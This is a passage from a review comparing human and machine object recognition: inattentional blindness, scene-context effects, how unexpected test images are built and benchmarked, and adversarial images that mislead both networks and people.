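| Cross; red or blue line | 844 | 27.7% | 23.0% |
| Cross; red line, with confidence ratings | 5,296 | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| Squares; black or white shape | 977 | 57.3% | 39.7% (colour), 52.6% (form), 55.1% (side) |
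| Squares; orange or green shape | 8,069 | 29.0% | 27.6% (colour), 26.4% (form), 28.7% (side) |

The 39.7% is probably too low. People who had noticed nothing could reason that they would have noticed a shape in the colour they were counting, and so guess the other colour. To remove this clue, Nartker and colleagues used orange and green shapes in the last experiment, and the correction then made little difference.

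They reject the calculation because it sorts people into those who saw the object and those who did not. They think seeing comes in degrees, and that inattention weakens perception without eliminating it. Even so, the remaining sensitivity was slight. In the largest experiment, only about 54% of the people who denied noticing the shape correctly picked its form from two options, when guessing would give 50%.

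To find out whether people lean towards saying no, Nartker and colleagues left out the extra object for a third of the participants in their second experiment and a quarter in the last two, but asked everyone the same questions. In the last experiment, 71% of the people who were shown an extra object said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those who weren't shown one. Misses were therefore much more common than false alarms, which the researchers interpret as a conservative bias in reporting.

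That interpretation depends on their view that seeing comes in degrees. Suppose instead that 69% of people saw the shape clearly, everyone else saw nothing, and 7% of those who saw nothing said yes anyway. This would produce the same 71% and 7% without anyone underreporting what they saw. The forced guesses are better evidence of underreporting, because people who saw nothing should do no better than chance.

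The reviewers also disputed the result for the most confident people. In the third experiment, 204 participants were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, yet as a group they guessed the line's side better than chance. Eighteen of them also said they were highly confident of the side, and 14 of these were right. One reviewer thought the 18 had misread the scale, and expected the effect to disappear without the 14 who were right. Nartker and colleagues reply that a person can be sure there was no line and equally sure that, if there was one, it was on the left.

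Removing only the 14 correct answers would bias the result towards chance, so a fair analysis must exclude all 18. The reported d′ corresponds to roughly 120 correct guesses out of 204. Without the 18, about 106 of 186 guesses are correct, or 57%, which is close to the upper limit of what guessing could produce. The claim that even confident people retain some sensitivity therefore depends heavily on a few odd responses.

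Another objection was that the experiments had no full-attention trial to show how many people could see the object when they looked for it. Nartker and colleagues answer that they used standard tasks and that hardly anyone looking for an orange shape would miss it if it was on screen for five seconds. This is plausible for the orange shape but less so for a thin line shown for a fifth of a second.

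A second reviewer pointed out that many earlier experimenters had asked more than one question. Of the people who said no to Simons and Chabris's first question, only one mentioned the figure when asked a later one. Nartker and colleagues respond that these were all yes-or-no questions, and that people may be reluctant to take back a no. Neisser and a colleague had avoided this problem by stopping the umbrella film and making people choose between pictures of the woman and of a boy with a soda can. After a correction for guessing, about 30% had noticed her, much the same as in ordinary interviews.

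Correct guesses do not prove conscious seeing either. The same reviewer noted that people can guess above chance about images that flash by too quickly for them to see. Nartker and colleagues now call their claim about awareness tentative and secondary to the finding about sensitivity. A rate from a yes-or-no question measures failures to report, so it should be compared with a model's failures to report, not with the model's accuracy when it has to choose between two answers.

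### Human rates that a comparison can cite

Each rate below is for a particular task, object and viewing time. Only the radiologists were chosen for their expertise.

| What people were doing | Unexpected object | Failed to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a film with no task (Neisser) | Woman with an umbrella, about 4 seconds | None |
| Judging whether a road was safe (Pammer and colleagues) | Child running towards the road, 1.5 seconds | 10% |
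| Counting the black team's passes in a single-camera film (Simons and Chabris) | Black gorilla, 5 seconds | 2 of 12 |
| Counting the white team's passes in the same film (Simons and Chabris) | Black gorilla, 5 seconds | 7 of 12 |
| Counting white dots (Wallisch and colleagues) | Black object at eight times the dots' speed, 0.75 seconds | 16 of 65 |
| Counting white dots (Wallisch and colleagues) | Black object at the dots' speed, 6 seconds | 55 of 70 |
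| Counting the bounces of white squares (Nartker and colleagues) | Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29% of 8,069 |
| Searching chest scans for nodules (Drew, Võ and Wolfe) | Gorilla, for as long as the reader stayed on those images | 20 of 24 radiologists, 25 of 25 untrained people |

A model that has to count ribs while a star sits in the image is in roughly the radiologists' position, so their 83% miss rate is a reasonable figure to report beside its result. The detector that missed the elephant had no competing task, so the closest row is the one for people who just watched the film. Even that match is loose, because the film shows a woman walking across a basketball court, while the detector was given a still photograph of a living room with an elephant in it.

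## How people handle objects that do not belong in a scene

The people who missed the gorilla were busy with another task. People can also have trouble recognising a misplaced object when they have no other task and are looking in the right place, because they use what they know about a scene to recognise what is in it. How much trouble they have depends heavily on how long they can look and what question they have to answer.

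### Scene grammar and anchor objects

Võ (2026), in *Scene Perception*, uses the term scene grammar for people's knowledge of which objects belong in a scene (scene semantics) and where and how they sit in it (scene syntax). A fire hydrant standing on a kitchen floor violates the semantics because hydrants don't belong in kitchens, though it rests on the ground as it should. A frying pan hovering above the stove belongs in the kitchen but violates the syntax because pans can't float.

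Noticing that an object lacks support is hard to separate completely from recognizing the object. Henderson (1992) points out in *Object Identification in Context* that balloons and ceiling lights need nothing underneath them, so a viewer has to know what an object is before its floating looks wrong.

People can also use some objects to predict where others will be. Võ calls a shower or a bathtub an anchor object, because smaller things such as shampoo and towels have their usual places in or beside it. Someone searching a picture of a bathroom for the shampoo can look only around the shower. This saves time when the shampoo is in its usual place, but if someone has left it behind the toilet, the searcher will look in the wrong part of the room.

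### What a brief glimpse reveals

Stephen Palmer ran one of the earliest experiments on how people recognize objects that don't fit a scene in 1975, with 64 students. They looked at a line drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, for two seconds and then tried to name an object that appeared briefly on its own. According to a summary by ShortCutstv (2017), a publisher of teaching materials, they named 83% of objects correctly after a scene that fitted, 63% with no scene, and 49% after a scene that didn't fit. The score fell to 40% when the object didn't fit the scene but looked like one that did, such as a mailbox shaped like a loaf of bread shown after a kitchen.

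Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, put the object and the scene in one picture, whereas Palmer had shown them separately. Each of their 96 students first read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant". A line drawing of a scene then appeared for 150 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move to a second spot. A patch of random lines replaced the drawing, with a dot marking one position, and the student said whether the named object had been at that position.

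The students missed 24.9% of objects that were in a normal relation to the scene and 45.0% of those that were not. In the terms used here, this is a context cost of about 20 percentage points. To separate it from a general reluctance to say yes, Biederman and colleagues calculated d′ from the hit rate $H$ (the share of "yes" answers when the object was there) and the false alarm rate $F$ (the share when it was not):

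$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ was 1.62 for objects that broke no rule, and it fell to 1.14, 0.78 and 0.54 for objects that broke one, two and three rules.

Some violations did much more harm than others. These are the figures after a correction for differences in the objects' size, camouflage and distance from the centre of gaze:

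| Relation violated | Example | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | A hydrant on the pavement | 1.70 |
| Interposition | The building behind the hydrant shows through it | 1.77 |
| Probability | A hydrant in a kitchen | 1.42 |
| Support | A hydrant floating in the air | 1.24 |
| Position | A hydrant on top of a mailbox | 1.05 |
| Size | A hydrant larger than a building | 0.61 |

The hydrant in the kitchen is the case most similar to the elephant in the living room, and it was one of the milder ones. Objects of the wrong size were the hardest to detect. Later researchers used giant objects to test this effect in both people and networks.

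Biederman and colleagues also tested whether a misplaced object made people miss the normal objects in the same scene, which they called "innocent bystanders". A sofa floating over a street did not make people more likely to miss the hydrant on the pavement below. By contrast, the elephant that Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted into a living room changed the detector's output for other parts of the picture. This suggests that people and that detector may differ, but the two experiments used different pictures, and only the people knew which object to look for.

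In a second experiment, 48 people saw the scenes for the same 150 milliseconds but judged whether the object was in a normal relation to its surroundings. They detected 88% of the violations and wrongly flagged 10% of the normal objects. So people can tell from a single glance that a hydrant is out of place, although they often can't say after a similar glance that a hydrant was there. The comparison isn't exact, because in the second experiment the dot appeared before the scene and showed people where to look.

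### The objection that people were guessing

People who are shown a farm and asked whether it contained a chicken may say yes because farms have chickens. A d′ score is meant to remove this bias, but Hollingworth and Henderson argued in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?* (1998) that Biederman and colleagues' calculation had not removed it. On trials where the named object was absent, 70% of the names fitted the scene and 30% did not. Biederman and colleagues had averaged the false alarms over both kinds of name and used that average to calculate d′ for both fitting and misplaced objects.

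Suppose people detect both kinds of object equally well but are readier to say yes to a name that fits. For fitting objects, they say yes on 75% of trials when the object is there and on 37% when it is not. For objects that don't fit, they say yes on 50% and 16%. Each pair gives a d′ of about 1.0, so there is no real difference. The averaged false alarm rate is

$$0.7 \times 37\% + 0.3 \times 16\% \approx 31\%$$

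Replacing both rates with 31% raises d′ to about 1.2 for the fitting objects and lowers it to 0.5 for the others. The resulting advantage for fitting objects is an artifact of a guessing habit.

Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment and found the usual advantage for objects that fit the scene when they averaged the false alarms, but not when they calculated separate rates for names that fit the scene and names that didn't. They then withheld the name until after the picture, so that it couldn't prepare people for a particular object. They found no difference in one of these experiments, and in the other people did better with objects that didn't fit. They also had people choose between two objects that both fit the scene or both didn't, so that the scene gave no clue to the answer, and again found no benefit from a fitting scene.

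In a follow-up, *Object identification is isolated from scene semantic constraint* (1999), Hollingworth and Henderson asked people to tell apart two examples of the same type of object. People were no better at this when the object suited the scene. The researchers concluded that people recognise objects without help from their knowledge of the scene.

Their objection is strongest for objects in the wrong kind of scene. It explains less well why people missed the hydrant on top of a mailbox, because "hydrant" is a plausible guess for a street scene wherever the hydrant stands.

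Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, also found problems with the changed design. If a scene contained an object that didn't fit, that object was always the one tested, while nothing singled out the fitting objects. People also saw the same objects and scenes many times, which could have weakened the effect. A 2004 experiment by Davenport and Mary Potter had avoided both the repetition and the suggested names. Each colour photograph showed a prominent object pasted into a setting. Participants saw the photograph for 80 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and then typed what the object was.

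People named an object more accurately when it fitted its setting, such as a pig on a farm, than when it did not. They also named the setting more accurately when the object belonged there. They identified objects best with no background, perhaps because even a fitting scene made the object harder to pick out. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) replicated the advantage of fitting over unfitting backgrounds for naming objects. Davenport (2007) found that people also reported two objects more accurately when both came from the same kind of setting, whether or not they suited the background.

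People asked to type an object's name can still guess it from the scene. Someone who glimpses a football field and a blurred figure may type "football player", and that guess will be right more often when the figure fits the scene. Yao (2011), in *The Scene Superiority Effect*, therefore adapted a test from research on reading, in which people tell D from K more easily at the end of WORD and WORK than in a meaningless string. Both letters make a word, so knowing words doesn't help people guess which letter appeared. Similarly, Yao showed a computer or a printer for 22 milliseconds in the middle of an office or a city scene. Both objects suit an office, so the office gives no clue about which one appeared.

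The results were weak. One measure of sensitivity showed a small, borderline statistically significant advantage for the office, and d′ showed none. Some of the office photographs also contained computers or printers, and one participant had just looked for a patch of blue where the computer's screen would be. There was no overall effect in an earlier version with eight objects, or in a later one with computer-drawn rooms when Yao compared fitting and unfitting scenes directly.

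*Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports two online experiments with 300 people that had the opposite result. Participants were worse at perceiving objects that fitted the scene, both when detecting a change and when telling objects apart in a test designed to exclude bias. This agrees with the theory that the brain predicts what it will see and does less processing of whatever matches the prediction.

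There is good evidence that people name misplaced objects less accurately after a glimpse, but only weak evidence that they see them less well. Henderson also suggested that people might identify both kinds of object equally well, then forget the misplaced one before they answer. Researchers would have to settle this question before making claims about how people and models process these objects. They don't have to settle it to compare how often each names the object correctly, since a model, like people, may guess from the scene.

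Expectations can lead people to remember objects that weren't there. In 1981 William Brewer and James Treyens had people wait in an office, then asked them in another room to recall what the office had contained. ShortCutstv reports that almost a third remembered books, although there were none, and that people were less likely to recall a picnic hamper, a bottle of wine or a skull than the desk and chair. GPT-5 made a similar error when it reported a ball on an empty baseball field, but it had the picture available when it answered, while the people were relying on memory.

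### Where people look when they have time

When people can look at a scene for several seconds, a misplaced object often gets more attention than a fitting one. Researchers measure this with eye trackers, which record fixations, the pauses of roughly 300 milliseconds between eye movements. In 1978 Geoffrey Loftus and Norman Mackworth told people to study line drawings for a memory test. People looked sooner, more often and for longer at a misplaced object, such as an octopus on a farm, than at a fitting one in the same scene, such as a tractor.

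Later studies confirmed that people look longer at misplaced objects, but not always that they look at them sooner. Henderson and colleagues found in 1999 that people returned to misplaced objects more often and looked at them longer, but did not first look at them any sooner. Peter De Graef and colleagues had people count meaningless shapes scattered among real objects, so nobody had to memorise the scene. People still looked longer at misplaced objects, such as a teacup in a playground, but only after they had already looked at several other places. Võ describes the longer looks as established, but says researchers still debate whether a misplaced object also attracts the eye from a distance.

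Long looks at a misplaced object are poor evidence that people struggle to recognise it. Davenport notes that people may identify an object in less time than one fixation takes, so they could be spending the extra time working out why it is there, or looking longer out of interest.

In *Scene Grammar in Human and Machine Recognition of Objects and Scenes*, Bayat, Koh and colleagues gave 20 people five seconds per scene to decide whether it contained something that didn't belong. Out-of-place objects received 31.5% of fixations, compared with 11.3% for the object in the matching normal scene. The participants had been told to look for such objects, so this is weak evidence of how much attention the objects would get otherwise. The odd objects were also larger, filling 4% of the picture on average compared with 2.7% for the normal ones. Size probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because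 after the researchers removed pictures with large or central objects, the share of fixations alone was still enough to classify about 81% of the scenes correctly as normal or odd.

*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Damiano and colleagues in which highly expected and highly incongruous objects both drew more attention than moderately fitting ones. Attention therefore does not rise steadily as an object fits less well, and an experimenter who uses only mildly odd objects may find that they attract little attention.

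### Brain responses to misplaced objects

Electrodes on the scalp can detect a response to a misplaced object well before people press a button. Researchers show many pictures and average the voltage that follows each one. Objects that don't fit their scene produce a more negative voltage than objects that do, in two components called the N300 and the N400. The N stands for negative and the number for the approximate delay in milliseconds. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered the N400 in 1980 using sentences whose last word made no sense.

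These recordings support the idea that people quickly register a conflict between an object and its scene. To respond to a teacup as out of place in a playground, the brain must have worked out something about both the object and the kind of scene it is in. That fits the high detection rate in Biederman and colleagues' second experiment, where participants took 0.85 seconds on average to respond. But a larger N400 can't show that the person recognised the object correctly, or that they would have named it faster in its usual place. A comparison with a model also needs people's answers, because a model has no scalp voltage to measure.

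### How viewing time and task change the context cost

People are worse at identifying an object when it is out of place and they only glimpse it. Being out of place can help when they are asked whether anything doesn't belong, or when they have time to look at the object again. A misplaced hydrant can therefore cause errors in one experiment and be the object people inspect most closely in another.

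In one of Yao's experiments, where students were under little time pressure, the background scene barely affected accuracy. Students had up to three seconds to choose between two objects, such as a toaster and a mixer, and the picture stayed on the screen until they chose. They took about 0.63 seconds on average and were right 97.8% of the time. Compared with a scrambled background, a fitting scene raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and an unfitting one lowered it by 0.4. The difference between fitting and unfitting scenes was therefore about 0.7 points, compared with about 20 in the 150-millisecond experiment by Biederman and colleagues.

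Those two experiments differ in more than viewing time. Yao's students knew that only two objects were possible, the objects were near the centre of the screen, and the students' scores were so high that they left little room for a scene to help or hurt. To isolate the effect of viewing time, an experimenter should show the same pictures to different groups for, say, 80 milliseconds, 200 milliseconds and as long as they like, and ask everyone to type the object's name.

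If viewing time is what matters, people should do clearly worse on misplaced objects than on objects that fit the scene in the shortest condition, and little or no worse in the longest. With no other task and unlimited time, they should name an elephant in a living room almost every time. If they still score 20 points lower on misplaced objects with unlimited time, those objects are probably harder to recognise for some other reason, such as small size or clumsy editing, and the experimenter should replace the pictures before testing any model on them.

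## Choosing the unexpected inputs

People and models may fail to recognise a misplaced object because it is misplaced, or because it is small, half hidden or badly edited into the picture. To attribute the errors to the scene, an experimenter needs pictures in which only the scene around the object changes, which the elephant study lacked.

### The elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld and colleagues used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with a traced outline of each object. They cut an object out along its outline, pasted it into another photograph and left every other pixel unchanged. They moved the object across the picture ten pixels at a time and ran a detector at each position, which gave about a thousand test pictures for a typical pair of photographs. They chose the elephant by hand as an illustration. For the other tests, they drew pairs at random and discarded objects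 that were too large to move around or too small to recognise without their surroundings.

"The Elephant in the Room" tested five detectors, all trained on COCO and available in 2018. The detector that missed the elephant was the strongest of the five, scoring 43 out of 100 on COCO's standard measure of accuracy. The elephant also changed what this detector reported elsewhere in the room. When the elephant was in some positions, the detector stopped reporting a cup or a book, and in one position it relabeled a chair as a couch.

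To measure these side effects, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects through 29 photographs. At each position they matched the detector's boxes in the altered picture with its boxes of the same category in the original, and calculated

$$S = \frac{\sum w}{\max(|D|-1,\ |D_0|)}$$

Here $w$ is the overlap between two matched boxes, $|D_0|$ is the number of detections in the original picture, and $|D|$ is the number in the altered picture, minus one for the pasted object. A score of 1 means nothing else changed. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions, but at many of these the pasted object was covering something. Where its box touched no other object's box, the figure was 4.5%, so the pasted object did sometimes affect detections at a distance, but not often.

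These percentages describe the other objects in the picture. Rosenfeld and colleagues don't report how often the detectors missed the pasted object itself, although the missed elephant made the study famous. To choose their printed examples, they ranked the altered pictures by how many new categories the detector reported, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

The researchers suggest several causes, including the overlapping boxes described earlier, but they mainly suspect what they call feature interference. A detector classifies an object from a rectangular region that also contains background, and its layers mix in information from outside the rectangle. In one test, a 2018 detector called YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not correct the label. When the researchers also blanked the background inside the box,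 the label changed to "cat", and when they then put random noise outside the box, it changed to "dog".

Another possible cause is that the detectors had never seen certain categories of object together. To test this, Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects to a new place in the same photograph, and the errors continued. For example, a detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote". Unfamiliar combinations therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the paper shows only four such photographs and gives no error rates.

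The copied cow still had cut-out edges. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that such abrupt edges are unusual, but they did not test how much the edges contributed to the detector's failures. They could have tested this by pasting the same elephant into a photograph of a savannah. If the detector misses it there too, the living room is not the cause. The edges could also affect people differently, by making the elephant stand out, but the study did not test any people.

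### Four ways to make an unexpected picture

**Pasting** objects into pictures is easy, and experimenters can control for the edges it leaves by pasting objects into the normal pictures too. *Episodic memory and semantic knowledge interact to guide eye movements*, a study of visual search, used Photoshop to add the target to every scene, whether its location was expected or not. The *ObScene database* paper describes ObjAct, another set, with 120 scenes that have both fitting and unfitting objects digitally inserted. This control doesn't correct an object's size or lighting. An elephant that is too small for the room is wrong in both size and setting, and in the experiments by Biederman and colleagues, a wrong size did more harm than a wrong setting.

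**3D rendering**, which *When Pigs Fly* used, avoids cut-out edges because a computer draws the whole scene. The experimenter can change an object's size or lift it into the air and recalculate the shadows. But rendered rooms tend to be tidier than real ones, and a model trained on photographs may do worse on any rendering. The normal scenes in the comparison therefore have to be renderings too.

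**Photographing staged scenes** requires almost no editing. For a set called SCEGRAM, Öhlschläger and Võ photographed 62 scenes in and around people's homes. They hung objects from a transparent cord to make them float. They retouched the photographs only to remove the cord where it showed and to change the colour of a background object in three scenes. They also paired objects of similar shape, colour and size. For example, a cup replaces the toilet roll in a bathroom, and the toilet roll replaces the cup in a kitchen. Each object appears both where it belongs and where it doesn't, so a cup that is hard to recognise lowers the score in both conditions.

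*The Visual Integration of Semantic and Spatial Information of Objects* (Allegretti, D'Innocenzo and Coco, 2025) presents a larger set, VISIONS, of 1,136 photographs of indoor scenes. Each scene has an object on the left or right that either fits, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom, or doesn't, such as a flashlight there. 185 English speakers judged the objects and scenes, separately and together. Staging scenes is laborious, which keeps such sets small and mostly indoors.

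**Inpainting** uses an image generator to fill in part of a photograph. For COOCo, Merlo and colleagues removed an object from a scene, such as a laptop from an office, and generated replacements that were closely, moderately or barely related to the scene. They measured relatedness by how similar the words for the object and the scene are in a language database. They kept the replacements close to the original in real-world size by using ratings from *THINGSplus* (Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart, 2023), which covers 1,854 kinds of object.

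If a model can't name a piece of ham in the office, the ham may be too unexpected or the generator may have drawn it badly. Merlo and colleagues therefore also replaced the laptop with another laptop. Six vision-language models, the newest from 2025, correctly named the object in a marked region about 80% of the time for both the originals and the same-kind replacements. On a second measure, which also compares the answer with the picture, the replacements scored slightly higher. Inpainting does not seem to make a laptop harder to name, and may even help by producing a more typical laptop or one that stands out.

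Accuracy was only about 50% for new objects closely related to the scene, and about 40% for moderately or barely related ones. So about 30 points of the 40-point drop occurred even when the new object suited the room. This may be because the generator draws laptops better than other things, or because the models are unusually good at recognizing the original categories. The same-kind control doesn't rule out either explanation. The fairest estimate of how much accuracy drops because an object doesn't fit its context is the difference between closely and barely related objects, about 10 points.

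There is better evidence that the scene causes some of the errors. When Merlo and colleagues covered the background with visual noise, the models named objects barely related to the scene more accurately, and accuracy rose with the amount of noise. The object and its inpainting stayed the same, so only the surroundings can explain the improvement.

### Selection bias in ORIC

Photographs that already contain something odd need no editing, but the method of choosing them can produce the failures. For ORIC, Li and colleagues searched COCO and divided the labelled objects in each photograph into a larger and a smaller half by area. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the picture, and asked whether one of the smaller objects was also there. If GPT-5's answer was no, they kept that object as a possible subject for a question.

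This filter removes objects that a model could have guessed. It does not select objects that GPT-5 has trouble seeing, because GPT-5 couldn't see the picture. Suppose a model recognises 70% of objects and guesses the rest from the scene, getting two thirds of its guesses right. It scores 90% on all objects but 70% on those that remain after filtering, although it sees equally well in both cases. People who guess from the scene would lose points in the same way.

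Li and colleagues used CLIP to choose absent objects to ask about, selecting ones that seemed to match the scene in a photograph. Many vision-language models process pictures with an encoder like CLIP's, so this method may pick pictures that mislead those models more than they mislead people. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 correctly answered "no" for 96% of randomly chosen absent objects and 84% of those CLIP selected.

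The filter also favours small objects. About 45% of the objects in ORIC count as small, compared with 28% in POPE, an older test that asks about more ordinary objects. GPT-5 found roughly 88% of the objects in POPE and 72% of those in ORIC. With POPE's mix of sizes, it would have found about 75% of the objects in ORIC, so size explains only around a quarter of the gap.

Li and colleagues got their most dramatic result from a separate set of 50 questions, adapted from 25 "yes" and 25 "no" questions in POPE. They kept the photographs and correct answers but asked about a different object in each. For example, a question about a baseball bat on a baseball field became one about a vehicle. They scored four models from 2025 by F1, which balances the share of correct cases a model finds against the share of its answers that are right. Random guessing would score about 50.

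| Model | 50 POPE questions | Same photographs, new objects | POPE, larger sample | ORIC, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 61 | 89 | 79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98 | 58 | 88 | 80 |
| InternVL3-9B | 96 | 58 | 89 | 77 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 96 | 58 | 87 | 75 |

Scores drop 38 to 40 points on the small set and only 8 to 12 on the large ones. Li and colleagues chose the new objects by hand, and all four models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard selection would have lowered all four scores together. A vehicle can be smaller, blurrier or more hidden than a bat in the same photograph, so using identical photographs does not justify their claim that the drop "cannot be attributed to low-level visual difficulty." The large sets are better evidence and suggest a much smaller effect.

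Li and colleagues do not report how well people do on any of these questions. They scored a model against human answers to 200 ORIC questions, as an alternative to COCO's labels, but do not say how often the human answers matched those labels.

They also checked 300 questions by hand and rejected six, or 2%, because a label was wrong or the scene did not create the intended conflict. Such a low rate means wrong labels can't explain why the best of these models still answer about a fifth of ORIC's questions wrong. The 2% is not a human error rate, because checking whether a labelled train is in the picture is easier than answering a question about it without knowing the label.

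### Crops chosen by people and by machines

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest crops of a photograph that people could still recognise. They enlisted thousands of participants, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Less than Meets the Eye*. The search ended when people recognised a crop but mostly failed to recognise reduced versions of it. Choosing crops this way guarantees some drop in people's recognition at the last step, though not one as large as the 0.71 they found. An algorithm may not show a large drop at that step, because it may have failed several steps earlier or may still succeed several steps later. The algorithms' average drop of 0.14 is therefore weak evidence that they lack a sharp limit of their own.

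In 2019, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix used a machine to choose the crops. This time a neural network showed a moderately high drop and people showed a low one. But Srivastava's group searched every crop, which Ullman's search did not do. Funke and colleagues therefore used a procedure closer to Ullman's for the test described earlier, in which their network's drop was 0.99.

Firestone concludes that a fair test sometimes needs different materials for people and networks. Psychologists who study learning from rewards give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults, because using dollars would reveal little about how a rat learns. He accepts that people and networks rely on different parts of an image, but considers this a smaller difference than using different kinds of process to recognise objects. The difference in which parts they rely on may matter more to an engineer who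 has to predict what a camera system will miss.

Using separate materials for people and models can test a claim about process, but it can't show who fails more often. Suppose people and a model each miss the odd object in 100 of 1,000 pictures, and their misses are unrelated. If an experimenter keeps only the 100 pictures the model missed, the model scores 0% and people score about 90%. If the experimenter keeps only the pictures people missed, the scores are reversed. An experimenter who needs hard pictures can collect some that a first group of people missed and some that one model missed, then test new people and a different model on both sets.

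### A checklist for the pictures

1. **The object is visible.** People who have unlimited time and know where to look should be able to see it. It also has to remain visible at the resolution the model receives. Merlo and colleagues shrank the VISIONS photographs from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 for their model, which could make a small object much harder to recognise.

2. **Both sides can name the object in isolation.** SCEGRAM includes a photograph of each object on a white background, and VISIONS records how far people agree on its name. If either people or the model can't name a trombone on a white background, the experimenter should drop it for both.

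3. **The unexpected objects are about equally unexpected.** Li and colleagues judged that of 150 ORIC questions about objects that were present, 82 involved a strong conflict with the scene and 65 a borderline one. Ratings from people who won't take the test are a better guide than the similarity of two words, and the *ObScene database* provides them for 898 pairs of objects and scenes. Even people can disagree about what is odd. One of SCEGRAM's twelve raters reported imagining a hand that held up the floating object.

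4. **The model has not trained on the pictures.** Merlo and colleagues note that their models may have seen the original COCO photographs. If a model has seen the normal version of a picture but not the altered one, its context cost will look too large. The safest choice is to take new photographs of both versions after the model's training data ends, and keep them unpublished until the test is over.

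5. **Neither side's errors decide which pictures stay.** The experimenter should fix the set before anyone takes the test, drawing at random from the pictures that meet the other conditions. If a picture turns out to be faulty, the experimenter should remove it for both sides and report the scores with and without it.

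## Matching viewing conditions, instructions and answer options

People's scores on the same pictures depend on how the experimenter shows the pictures and what the experimenter asks. Kang and colleagues recruited 100 people online to answer two-choice questions about photographs. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right. For one group of questions, the gap was 24 percentage points.

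A matched comparison is a test of people and models in which the experimenter removes or allows for any differences like these that are irrelevant to the claim.

### Firestone's three moves

Firestone describes three ways to do this.

The first way to match conditions is to give machines the same limits as humans. Programs that play video games can have a complete view of the map and react faster than any person, and their strategies might look less strange without these advantages. Limiting the machine is right when people's performance depends on something outside the ability being tested, such as their eyesight or the screen.

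The second is to give humans the same limits as machines, for example by making people choose from a network's fixed list of labels. This suits cases where the experimenter can't remove the model's limit.

The third approach is to give people and models different tasks, each suited to the one taking it, as Funke and colleagues did when they let a network select its own minimal crops. This is right when the same materials would test different things in people and models. For out-of-context objects, an experimenter could adjust the difficulty separately for people and the model until each names 90% of objects in their usual scenes, then compare how much accuracy each loses when the objects appear out of context. This test can't show whether people or the model name more objects overall, because the experimenter has set their accuracy in usual scenes to be equal.

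All three moves are for claims about capacity or process. For a job claim, the right conditions are those of the job.

### Adversarial images and a model of the retina

Most adversarial alterations are too faint for people to see, and some are too small to change any pixel on an ordinary monitor, so people may resist them only because the misleading information never reaches their brains. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to remove this difference between people and models. They gave each of ten image networks an extra first layer that imitated the retina by blurring the picture more towards its edges. They then searched for alterations that made these networks mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. The alterations were strong enough for people to notice, at 32 of the 255 levels of brightness, but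 a person with time to look would still see a cat.

Each of 38 people sat 61 centimetres from a screen and saw a picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten patches of random noise followed, each lasting 20 milliseconds, and the person pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". As a control, some pictures had the same alteration flipped upside down, so that it disturbed the picture about as much but no longer lined up with its contents. The control changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright alteration misled them on 57% to 89%, depending on the pictures.

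People also made more errors with the upright alteration. In the same data, their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control (95% confidence interval), or about two thirds of a standard deviation (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*).

Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether the upright alteration had just covered up more of what people needed to see. They showed people pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. More than half the time, people chose the answer the alteration was designed to produce, which a loss of picture quality alone would not explain.

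Firestone presents this study as a case where the first move succeeded and a human-like limit on the input reduced an apparent difference between people and machines. But Elsayed and colleagues did not test people on pictures made without the retina layer. Their only evidence that the layer mattered was one picture of a cat, which looked less like a dog when they left the layer out. Veerabadran and colleagues later reported that the layer "was not essential" and that they could not detect a reliably strong benefit from it. The study by Elsayed and colleagues is therefore good evidence that people share some of the networks' sensitivity, but it gives little support to the idea that the eye explains why people usually seem immune.

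The effect also appeared without a short exposure. In a version of the cat and dog test with no time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that some of the original effect could have come from alterations that hid important parts of the picture, so they designed new tests in which two altered versions of one photograph stayed on the screen until the participant chose between them. In one test, people had to say which version looked more like a cat, or more like a truck, when the photograph showed neither. About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments, and their choices tended to match the networks' predictions.

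When no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness levels, people in one experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. A network that had not been used to create the alterations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. People and networks respond to some of the same patterns, but these patterns affect networks far more, even when people have unlimited time.

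### Choosing among a network's labels

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people the same kind of restricted choice as the network, which had to pick from a fixed list when it labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments with images that had fooled networks. In most of the experiments, participants had to guess which label a machine had given. In one, the question was simply "What is this?"

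Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement than the original percentages suggest. Both sets of figures appear here for five of the experiments:

| Images | Choice | Chance | Average agreement with the network | People whom Zhou and Firestone counted as agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% |
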